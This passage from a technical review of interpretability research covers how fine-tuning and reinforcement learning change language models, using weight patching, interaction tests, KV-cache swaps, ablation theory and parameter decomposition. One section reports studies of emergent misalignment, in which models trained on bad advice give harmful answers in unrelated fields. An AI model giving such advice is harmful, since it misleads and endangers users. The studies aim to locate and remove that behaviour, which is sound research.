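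Further interventions on the capital-letters task gave stronger evidence. Removing a few middle heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. In another test, Sun and colleagues copied the weights of the top 5% of components into the base models, which recovered a substantial part of the trained models' performance. Components chosen by weight patching did consistently better than those chosen by activation patching. The test itself favours weight patching, though, because it transplants weights and only weight patching ranks components by the effect of doing so.

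The choice of which weights to copy may also favour neurons over heads. All of a neuron's weights are copied to the base model, whereas a head will seem unimportant if its learned change lies in its keys or values. However, a separate before-and-after comparison is consistent with the patching results, since instruction training changed the weights of MLP layers more, on average, than those of attention layers.

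Testing every neuron exactly is slow. Sun and colleagues therefore adapted the gradient shortcut from attribution patching. If training changes a weight θ_p by Δθ_p, the estimated change in F from copying a component is

Σ Δθ_p · ∂F/∂θ_p,

summed over the component's weights, with the gradient taken in the base model. Dividing by the same difference as before gives the approximate score. As in attribution patching, the estimate is wrong when the response is curved, which can happen here because the effect of one weight in a component often depends on the others.

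The running times below are for three consumer graphics cards, averaged over the six tasks.

| Model | Heads: exact | Heads: estimate | Shared top 20 | Neurons: exact | Neurons: estimate | Shared top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 minutes | 4 seconds | 66% | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 minutes | 5 seconds | 68% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 52 minutes | 16 seconds | 66% | 20.4 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

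The exact method is practical to run on heads, so there is little reason to rely on the estimate for them. For neurons, the estimate is the only practical way to screen a large model, but in the largest one it misses about half of the 1,000 most important neurons. The three models come from different generations of Llama, so size may not be the only reason the estimate becomes less accurate.

### The four-cell test

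Weight patching copies one trained component into an otherwise unchanged base model, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination. Suppose training raises both weights of the two-neuron agent from 1 to 1.3. At a smell of 1, g becomes 1.69 and the agent moves right. Copying either weight alone gives g = 1.3, and the agent still moves left. Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern in early neurons. Removing a fairly small set could abruptly destroy the behaviour, although no single neuron accounted for it.

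Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured this kind of dependence between the early and late layers of a network. The test divides a base model B and its trained descendant D at the same layer. U_B and U_D are the activations that the two models' early layers produce, and L_B and L_D are their late layers. Combining each U with each L gives four runs. In each run, Y(U, L) is the logit of the descendant's preferred next token minus the logit of the base model's. The effect of installing the trained late layers is

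- after the base model's early layers: Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)
- after the descendant's early layers: Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

and the interaction is the difference between these differences,

C = Δ_D − Δ_B.

If C is near zero, the trained late layers work equally well on either model's early activations. If C is positive, they work better on the trained model's. In the two-neuron agent, with g as the output, Δ_B is 1.3 − 1 = 0.3 and Δ_D is 1.69 − 1.3 = 0.39, so C is 0.09.

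Zhou chose the tokens by letting both models continue the same prompt until their most likely next tokens first differed. The hybrid runs then processed the full text up to that point, so that the late layers computed their own attention from the activations they received.

The most surprising result came from OpenMath2, a descendant of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised the margin by 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed its own. The interaction, which is the second figure minus the first, was −0.15 logits, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Changes in the late layers can therefore have a large effect that doesn't depend on changes in the early ones.

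Other descendants of the same base model gave very different results. The figures below come from one set of 1,400 mixed prompts, with the division at layer 19 of 32. The three Tulu models come from successive stages of a single training process.

| Descendant of Llama-3.1-8B | Interaction C (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 |
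| Meta's Instruct model | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.73 |
| Tulu, final | +2.20 |

Zhou also continued the base model's training on either computer code or biomedical text. Each run improved the model's predictions in its own field by nearly 5%, but the interactions on the mixed prompts were almost exactly zero, so further training doesn't always make late layers depend on early ones. The biomedical model's interaction was 0.28 on biomedical prompts, so the size of the interaction can also depend on the prompts.

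Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from different families, the trained late layers added an average of 2.44 logits when they followed the trained early layers, but only 0.76, about a third as much, when they followed the base model's early layers. The trained model's token became the most likely one in 51% of cases with the trained early layers and in 22% with the base model's. These averages probably overstate the interaction between early and late layers at a typical disagreement, because the interaction was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements. The layer at which Zhou divided the models mattered less, since the interaction was positive in all five families at every division tested.

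### Changing only one thing about the training

Each four-cell test intervenes on finished networks, so it supports causal claims about how the layers of a particular model work together. It doesn't explain why OpenMath2 and Tulu differ, because their developers used different data, objectives and amounts of training, and any of these could be responsible. Comparing the released models therefore gives observational evidence about the effects of training, like comparing patients whose doctors chose different treatments.

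To test one possible cause, Zhou trained pairs of models that differed only in how the user requested a format. Both models in a pair had the same problems, target answers, number of training steps and settings. Each problem appeared with its answer in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and spelled backwards. One model received the request in ordinary English, and the other received a meaningless code such as "::DAX::", with a fixed code for each format. Both models learned the task, producing the requested format in at least 99.8% of held-out cases.

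The interaction was larger with codes than with English requests, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B (95% interval 3.07 to 9.47) and 4.18 logits in Llama-3.1-8B (2.11 to 6.70). Zhou repeated the comparison with three random seeds for each base model, and all six differences were positive, ranging from 2.09 to 9.50 logits.

This supports a claim about training because the experimenter assigned the cue and kept the rest of the training the same. Hammond and colleagues would call assigning the cue a pre-policy intervention, meaning one made before the model has settled on its decision rule. Repeating the experiment with different seeds also makes chance variation between training runs an unlikely explanation for the result. Training on the same target answers can therefore divide the work differently between early and late layers.

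A plausible explanation is that the base model's early layers already represent an English request for JSON, so the late layers can use that signal. The base model has never learned what "::DAX::" means, so the descendant's early layers must supply the meaning. But the two models' test prompts also contained different kinds of cue, so the experiment shows the combined effect of the cue in training and testing.

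The result is a difference between two interactions, and the interactions themselves varied. In Llama, two of the three models trained on codes still had negative interactions. Zhou also changed the comparison token after a first analysis, because the original rule had selected matching tokens in only 2 of 468 cases. Measuring only the target token's logit requires no comparison token and still gives positive differences of 2.15 in Qwen and 4.13 in Llama, though the interval for Qwen almost reaches zero.

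### Effects that pass through earlier tokens

Zhou's test divides a network by depth, whereas *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) divides the computation by position in the text. As a transformer generates an answer, it stores the attention keys and values it computed for every earlier token. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens influence later ones only through this store, called the KV cache. Giving the base model a fine-tuned model's cache tests whether the altered processing of the prompt is enough to produce the new behaviour, and the reverse swap tests whether the behaviour depends on that processing.

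Loos and Eberle trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The results of their interventions depended mostly on the type of task.

| What the fine-tuned model learned | Base model with fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with base cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions, such as always answering in German or refusing every request | behaviour mostly appears | behaviour mostly disappears |
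| Dispositions, such as agreeing with false claims or giving harmful advice | behaviour appears to a substantial degree | behaviour mostly disappears |
| Capabilities, such as extracting data into JSON or converting Georgian spelling to pronunciation | behaviour mostly stays absent | behaviour mostly remains |

The harmful advice is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in one field leads a model to give harmful answers in unrelated fields. In Qwen2.5-7B, training on bad medical advice made 7.2% of answers misaligned, compared with none in the base model. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout, including for the tokens of its own answer, 4.8% of its answers were misaligned.

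Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time and found that a few positions account for most of the shift. These were mainly in the system prompt and among the tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, especially the last token before the answer. These tokens are identical in every training example, which may make them an easy place for training to store a change that applies to every prompt.

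However, how much a behaviour depends on the cache varies with how the model was trained. At the standard learning rate, a Qwen model trained to answer in German never did so with the base model's cache. At ten times that rate it did so 64% of the time, and at twenty times 86%. Full fine-tuning at the standard rate gave about 60%. The opposite transfer was more stable. With the fine-tuned model's cache, the base model answered in German at least 78% of the time at every LoRA learning rate in the main comparison. A higher learning rate made little difference for capabilities. Loos and Eberle add that a cache can carry reasoning skills when researchers deliberately optimise it, so their results only show where ordinary fine-tuning puts a capability.

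These experiments limit how far the conclusion about entity tracking generalizes. Patching the processing of the prompt can produce refusals or answers in German, which the base model could already give. It mostly fails for skills such as data extraction, which require the fine-tuned weights while the model writes its answer.

### Separately trained models that misbehave alike

If fine-tuning often builds on parts the base model already has, separate training runs that produce the same fault might use the same parts. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this on three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that they had trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme sports advice, respectively.

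For each model, they calculated the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. They then patched each attention head before layer 23 from the fine-tuned model into the base model, one at a time, and ranked the heads by how far each moved the activations in the direction of this difference. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models. There were 368 candidates, so if the rankings were unrelated, even one shared head would appear in only about one in a thousand comparisons.

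As each model generated its answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the base model to check that the heads affect behaviour.

| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads from the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

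The replacement lowered misalignment without making the answers less coherent. Most of the medical model's misalignment remained, so other components must contribute to it. The researchers also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models and measured how strongly each model favoured prewritten misaligned answers over aligned ones. On average, heads from another model restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the model's own heads.

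This is good evidence of common parts within one base model, but the final tests used only nine prompts, and the medical model wrote all the prewritten answers. The experiment also doesn't isolate the weight changes responsible. The shared heads are in layers 18 and 21 of a 36-layer model (counting from zero), so three different sets of weight changes in earlier layers could feed into them.

### What reinforcement learning changes

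Reinforcement learning reliably raises language models' scores on reasoning tasks, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches new abilities or makes existing ones easier to trigger. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) investigated this question by examining the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 13 points during training on mathematics.

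The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, or "features", from a large learned list. Separate autoencoders number their features differently, so they trained a single one on activations from all the checkpoints. A feature's drift is its average strength at the end of training minus its average strength at the start.

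Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest change was over four times as great at layer 27 as at layer 6. Training strengthened features that respond to arithmetic symbols, the marks around formulas and the breaks between steps. It weakened features that respond to the objects and units in a problem. These before-and-after observations don't show on their own that the features affect the model's answers.

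Du and colleagues tested the effect of the strengthened features by adding them to the base model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. The share in the required format rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, compared with 53.3% for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly. The intervention therefore reproduces the main effect of a short period of reinforcement learning, which is mostly better formatting.

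Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a small set of features whose removal greatly reduced mathematical accuracy, but adding these features to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. The features seem to depend on other parts of the trained network, as do the late layers Zhou studied in instruction-tuned models.

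Another result, from a related mathematics model, suggests that the base model already had much of the ability. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong with its single most likely answer. When the base model made 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. A correct final number doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, but lucky guesses are unlikely to explain an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt.

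Training may also change what a model writes down while it reasons. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied this using checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. The task was to add numbers of up to six digits, which requires carrying a 1 from one column to the next.

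Probes could detect arithmetic carries about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, but interventions did not show that the models use this information. One method searched for the part of the activations that represents a carry and swapped it between problems. This produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and 12.5% after reinforcement learning. Ordinary activation patching never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts.

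Dalton learned more by intervening on the written reasoning, giving each checkpoint the reasoning that another had written and asking for the final answer. Given the same text, all three checkpoints were about equally accurate, and all did better with text from the checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning. The improvement therefore came from writing more useful reasoning, not from using reasoning better. Dalton leaves open whether the receiving models calculated with the text or extracted an answer from it.

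Dalton also blocked the models' attention to pairs of statements in which a carry is worked out and then used. In the checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning, this changed the relevant digit more often than blocking random pairs did. In the supervised checkpoint, the difference was within the margin of error. The three checkpoints also differ in their training data, so these experiments can't show that reinforcement learning itself, rather than its data, made the reasoning more useful.

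Researchers can study individual decisions more closely in chess because a computer can check each move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play and used reinforcement learning on puzzles in which every position has one best move.

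They again used observation, comparing the models' choices before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mainly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes turned a very unlikely correct move into a likely one, but it also reinforced wrong moves. This helps explain why training consistently improved success on a single attempt, while the larger models' chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly. If training makes a wrong move dominant, further attempts will mostly repeat it.

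The finding about hard puzzles is consistent with the result on the 29 mathematics problems, because a move the model almost never makes still has some probability. Reinforcement learning can reward only moves that the model tries, so what the model learned earlier should affect how much reinforcement learning can add. Shen and colleagues tested this by varying model size and the amount of pretraining before reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in the computing used for reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared when they repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

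## Removing weights and why the result can differ from patching

Weight patching requires two related models. With only one, researchers can remove weights and see which decisions change. A component may matter even if removing it changes little, since patching it could still reverse the decision.

### Projecting a direction out of a weight matrix

Setting all of a component's weights to zero removes everything it does. A narrower edit removes a single direction. Suppose an attention head has computed a list of numbers a, and its output matrix W turns them into the vector Wa, which the head adds to the residual stream. To remove a direction u of length 1, the researcher replaces W with

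W(I − uuᵀ).

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and uuᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along u. The head's output loses

Wa − W(I − uuᵀ)a = (Wu)(u · a),

which is a fixed vector, Wu, multiplied by the amount of u in the activation. For example, let a = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), and let the rows of W be (1, 2) and (0, 1). The head's output is (11, 4). The edit sets the first column of W to zero, so the output becomes (8, 4). The difference, (3, 0), is 3 times Wu. This is a soft intervention because the output still depends on the other entry of a.

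Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that, for a single component, this weight edit is equivalent to leaving the weights unchanged and subtracting the term the edit removes from the component's output on every input. The head computes a before it applies W, so changing W cannot change a. Both methods therefore add the same vector to the stream, so all later layers compute the same values.

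In five small transformers, the two methods never differed by more than 0.000008 logits, which is rounding error. When Khemais estimated the direction from different data for each method, the gap reached 6.6 logits, so the test could have detected a real difference.

Khemais introduces patching as an operation on activations and weight removal as an operation on weights. For a single component, the proof shows that the two disagree because patching inserts the component's value from another input while removal inserts nothing, not because one acts on activations and the other on weights.

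### Sufficient but not necessary

To compare the two, Khemais uses a simplified network in which each component adds a fixed direction vᵢ to the stream, in an amount αᵢ that depends on the input x:

F(x) = F₀(x) + α₁(x)v₁ + … + αₖ(x)vₖ.

F₀ is everything the network computes without these components. The decision depends on a score, a weighted sum of the entries of F(x) plus a constant. A positive score selects branch A and a negative score selects branch B.

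Let cᵢ(x) be component i's contribution to the score, and take two inputs, x_A with a positive score and x_B with a negative one. On x_B,

- patching in the component's value from x_A changes the score by cᵢ(x_A) − cᵢ(x_B);
- removing the component changes the score by −cᵢ(x_B).

Patching measures how much a component's contribution differs between two inputs, while removal measures its total contribution on one of them, so either result can be large when the other is small.

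In Khemais's example, two components each contribute 1 to the score on x_A and −0.5 on x_B, and nothing else contributes. The score is 2 on x_A and −1 on x_B.

| Intervention on x_B | First component | Second component | Score | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Patch the first | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Patch the second | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Remove the first | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |
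| Remove the second | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | B |

Patching either component adds 1.5 to the score and flips the decision, while removing either adds only 0.5 and does not flip it. Each component is therefore sufficient to switch the network to branch A, but neither is necessary to keep it on branch B. Neither is necessary for branch A on x_A, because removing one lowers the score from 2 to 1, which still selects branch A.

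Removing a component can also change the score when patching it does not. If the component contributes −2 to the score on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, but removing it on x_B raises the score from −1 to 1.

These disagreements can occur even when the components don't interact. The score is a plain sum, so patching from x_A to x_B and from x_B to x_A gives effects of equal size. The disagreements don't require self-repair either, since no component responds to the loss of another. A small removal effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, even in a network with no backup components.

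### When removal merges two branches

Some networks must handle two kinds of input differently to answer correctly, for example by decoding a word in one case and reading it directly in the other. Removing the components responsible for this difference can make the network treat both kinds alike, which Khemais calls a conditional collapse.

Suppose the scores are 3 on x_A and −1 on x_B, and the network is right in both cases. The removed components contributed 2 on x_A and −2 on x_B. Without them, both scores are 1, so the network uses branch A for both inputs and gets x_B wrong.

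Khemais proves that both scores equal the midpoint of the original scores after removal if and only if the removed contributions are equal and opposite on the two inputs and the rest of the network gives both inputs the same score. Since the midpoint depends only on the original scores, any two removals that meet these conditions must result in the same branch.

No trained network will meet the conditions exactly, so Khemais also gives a version with tolerances. Let m be the midpoint, q the average of the removed contributions over the two inputs, and d the score on x_A minus the score on x_B after the removal. The new scores are m − q + d/2 and m − q − d/2. Both have the same sign as m whenever

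|m| > |q| + |d|/2.

### Normalisation and later layers

The additive model assumes that removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. This assumption fails even within one transformer layer, because the MLP reads the residual stream after the attention heads have written to it and a normalisation step has rescaled the whole stream.

A common form of normalisation divides the stream by its root mean square. For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square is about 3.54, so the MLP receives (0.85, 1.13). If a researcher removes a head that supplied the 3, the stream becomes (0, 4) and the MLP receives (0, 1.41). The second entry of the MLP's input grows by a quarter, although the edit did not change that entry in the stream.

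Let r be the stream after the attention heads, η the vector that the edit removes from it, and g the combination of normalisation and MLP. If the researcher leaves the MLP's weights alone, the additive model misses a change of

g(r − η) − g(r).

For small edits, the error is roughly proportional to η, and Khemais bounds the remainder by a constant times the square of η's length. If the researcher removes only the MLP, both η and the error are zero.

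The formula gives the exact error in the score only when the layer feeds the output directly. Otherwise, the altered stream also changes the output of later layers. Their normalisation can shrink the error and their weights can enlarge it, and the theory does not determine which effect is stronger.

### Tests on small transformers

Khemais tested the theory on five four-layer transformers. Each prompt contained three key-value pairs, then a marker and one more token. After marker A, the token was one of the keys. After marker B, it was a coded form of a key, which the network had to decode. In both cases, the right answer was the key's value.

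In one network, removing a single direction from an attention head made the network decode tokens in marker-A prompts that it should have read literally. It gave the corresponding wrong answer on 93% of these prompts, but still correctly answered 96% of the marker-B prompts, which contain coded tokens. When Khemais also removed part of the MLP in the same layer, the network made the opposite error, reading 98% of the coded tokens literally while answering almost all the marker-A prompts correctly. The larger removal broke the collapse condition because q was 6.3 logits, above the midpoint of 4.2.

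Patching and removal also gave different results for a single MLP in a network trained on the same task. Patching the MLP changed the answer in 85% of cases. With the MLP removed, the network still answered correctly on 57% of prompts of the kind that had received the patch.

Across the five networks, Khemais tested all 39 combinations of the components that patching had identified. The interaction was the largest gap, in logits, between the score that the additive model predicted and the edited network's actual score. The larger the interaction, the less often the additive model predicted the network's answer, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A second task, tested on one smaller network, gave −0.90 over 15 combinations. These correlations are less impressive than they look because both quantities compare the same prediction with the same network, so large errors in the score should usually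 go with more wrong answers.

The first 14 combinations suggested a clear threshold. The additive model worked when the interaction was below 6.78 logits and failed when it was above 9.95, and no combinations fell between those values. Khemais then applied this rule unchanged to all 39 combinations. Nine did not fit the rule, and seven fell between the two values. Khemais withdrew the claim of a threshold and kept only the correlation.

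The tolerance condition held in 10.0% of the 4,680 cases, each a pair of inputs under one removal. The pair collapsed, with both inputs ending on the midpoint's side, in 44.5% of cases. The condition therefore misses most collapses, partly because the midpoint averages a positive and a negative score and so tends to be small. The condition is more useful for ranking removals. For removals where it held for fewer than 5% of pairs, 32% of pairs collapsed on average, compared with 88% for removals where it held for more than a quarter.

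### The Hydra effect

When part of a large language model is removed, later layers can compensate and hide much of the effect. McGrath and colleagues reported this self-repair in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect.

One study tested a 32-layer language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. It compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer with the layer's total effect. It measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and letting all later layers recompute.

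For most layers and prompts, the total effect of disabling a layer was smaller than its direct effect, because later layers compensated for part of the loss. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since disabling a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. Compensation increased with the layer's direct effect, and at layer 23 a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variation. Compensation was incomplete at every layer after the thirteenth, so disabling those layers still had some effect.

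Wang's team found backup heads in GPT-2 and suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had produced them. McGrath and colleagues saw the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They suggest that training may occasionally break components by itself and so favour networks that still work when this happens, but they did not test this.

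### Backups and counterweights

Compensation lowers the importance scores of both the removed component and its backup. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026). Removing only the three main Name Mover heads did little damage, as Wang's team had found. Removing them together with the eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

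Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring each head's effect in the intact model and again with the main heads removed, then ranking heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that uses only the intact model and 50% by chance. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method does not simply detect heads that respond to any disturbance. However, researchers must already know which main heads to remove.

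Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair after a component is removed often comes from other components that were already working against it. They studied how four language models judge whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons account for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right answer and the wrong one.

They changed the core neurons' activations by graded amounts λ. A value of 1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on a matching statement of opposite truth, and 0 is the midpoint. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the margin roughly follows a straight line,

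E = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for that component. When γ is negative, Ahmad and colleagues call the component a counterweight. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component lowers the margin by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 1 when the core signal is at its midpoint. An experimenter who compared only these two states might think that the component had switched on to repair the damage, when it had followed one rule throughout.

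Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well.

The scale also shows how strong an ordinary removal can be. If a core neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, swapping in the false value removes that difference of 2 and corresponds to λ = −1. Setting the activation to zero removes its full level of 5 and corresponds to λ = −4. This example applies Khemais's distinction between a difference and a level to one neuron.

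The straight line holds only between −1 and 1, so it does not describe a removal as strong as this one. Ahmad and colleagues also studied a single task and selected components whose output directions correspond to words about truth, so the share of counterweights may differ for other tasks or components. Their account is compatible in principle with dormant backups. For example, a component with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 at the midpoint.

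### Splitting the weights into parts

All these experiments use heads, neurons or layers as components, although the network's computations may not follow those boundaries. Parameter decomposition instead tries to learn the components from the weights.

Projecting out a direction subtracts a simple matrix, Wuuᵀ, which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of output. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. Recent decomposition methods write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts plus a remainder:

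W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each part reads from its direction V and writes to its direction U. Any matrix can be split into a sum of such parts in infinitely many ways, so the methods look for a sum in which each input needs only a few parts and removing any of the others barely changes the output.

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each of its parts was as large as the whole network, which required a lot of memory, and researchers had to choose in advance how many parts each input should use. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025) removed both problems by using rank-one parts and training a second network to estimate which parts each input needs.

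That second network gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. During training, the algorithm multiplies the part by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A part with g = 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1, and one with g = 0.4 any strength from 0.4 to 1. Training adjusts the parts and the importance estimates so that the masked network gives nearly the same output as the original.

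The random masks matter because removing all the supposedly unneeded parts at once is too weak a test. Two of those parts may cancel each other out, like the two connections in the Space Invaders agent, so removing both can hide their effects. Random masks often weaken one more than the other, which forces the method to count both as important.

Random masks rarely include the most damaging combinations, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the values of r that change the output most. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, minimises a weighted sum of five terms.

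| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in output under the worst masks the adversary finds |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | Using many parts at each position |
| Frequency minimality | Parts that many positions need |
| Remainder size | A large Δ |

The frequency term separates unrelated functions that happen to fit into one rank-one part. For a part with importance 1 at n positions and 0 elsewhere, the penalty is proportional to n·log₂(1 + n). This quantity is about 25.4 for one part used at eight positions, but 18.6 in total for two parts used at four positions each. The importance term alone would not favour the split, since the total number of uses is eight either way.

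### What the newest version recovered

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which the model used 9,972 overall and an average of 205 at each position. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many available parts, the number in use hardly changed. This suggests that the method does not keep splitting the model into narrower parts when more are available.

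Some parts span more than one attention head. One query part and one key part in the second layer direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced this attention, while removing other query parts from the layer had little effect. Testing one head at a time would reveal only some of this mechanism.

The reconstruction was far from perfect. With every part at full strength and the remainder left out, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With random masks, it did about as well as the original had after 27% of its training, and with only the parts whose importance was above zero, after 12%.

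The adversary did much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts make the model's predictions worse than uniform guessing.

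Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to withstand every attack, because an adversary can add up many tiny effects that would normally cancel. This argument is reasonable, but they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they expect better decompositions are possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one part by hand so that the model completed emoticons with the letter "o". A small LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and they say they had picked an easy case. They suggest applying the method to the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, which would divide a training change into parts that researchers could remove one at a time.

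### Whether the parts are unique

If the parts are real mechanisms, repeating the decomposition should find them again. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) compared two full decompositions of the four-layer model, started from different random seeds. They matched each part with its closest counterpart and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged only 0.48 for the directions that parts write and 0.51 for those they read.

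Some of the mismatch may be harmless. A matrix that passes a two-dimensional signal through unchanged can be split into two rank-one parts along any two perpendicular directions. Two runs could therefore split it differently and both reproduce it correctly, although the separate parts would have no meaning on their own. Other causes are more worrying. Query and key directions can rotate together without affecting the output, so a run may learn directions that the original network doesn't use. A run may also stop before reaching a good solution.

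Vigouroux and Sharkey's method decomposes only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leaves the rest as one large remainder. Two runs with different seeds agreed closely on the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The method found 77 parts, whereas the full decomposition of the same model uses 1,708 on these prompts. The method can merge parts that always act together on the chosen inputs, so the number of mechanisms it finds depends partly on which inputs the researcher chooses.

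Their strongest evidence comes from an edit to a 12-layer model. They took two pairs of parts, each with one part for "numpy" and one for "pandas", and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. Training had not optimised the parts for this swap, so its success suggests they correspond to something the model uses. The swap does not show that they are the only parts that would work.

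All these methods can also miss backup mechanisms. They look for the fewest parts that reproduce the output, so if either of two mechanisms is enough, they may find only one. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number using two attention layers, either of which could do the job alone, and their decomposition missed many of the redundant parts. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in a language model's handling of CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. Removing every part that a method links to a fact could therefore leave a working copy of that fact in the model.

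## How an altered decision spreads through an episode

Most experiments described so far measured a single decision, such as the next word in a sentence. An agent makes many decisions in a row, and each action changes what it observes next, so an edit that alters one decision can alter all later ones. Working out the effect on a whole episode requires a causal model that covers every step.

### Agent and environment as one graph

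Ortega describes each step t of an episode with four equations:

- w_t = W(w_(t−1), a_(t−1), ω), the state of the world;
- o_t = O(w_t, ω), what the agent observes;
- m_t = M(m_(t−1), o_t, ω), the agent's memory;
- a_t = A(m_t, ω), its action.

The random seed ω is the outside input that supplies every chance event. Writing out the equations for each step in turn, or "unrolling" them, gives one long graph, which has no loops because the agent's action affects the world only at the next step.

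An altered signal can affect later decisions in two ways. It can change the agent's action, which can then change the world and the next observation, or it can persist in memory. A language-model agent keeps much of its memory as text, since its earlier actions and sometimes its earlier reasoning stay in the prompt.

The network's weights are part of the functions M and A. If we add them to the graph as a variable, it has arrows into the memory and the action at every step. This gives three kinds of edit with different consequences:

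- If a researcher changes one activation at one step, the original network handles whatever follows.
- If the researcher repeats the edit at every step, the altered network also handles the new situations that its own altered actions bring about.
- A weight change likewise acts at every step and changes which situations the agent meets. It also applies in situations that the researcher never examined.

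Some repeated edits are equivalent to weight changes. For example, adding the same vector to a layer's output at every step is the same as changing the layer's bias. In practice, researchers often choose the vector to suit the situation or stop adding it once it has had the intended effect, which a fixed change to the bias cannot reproduce.

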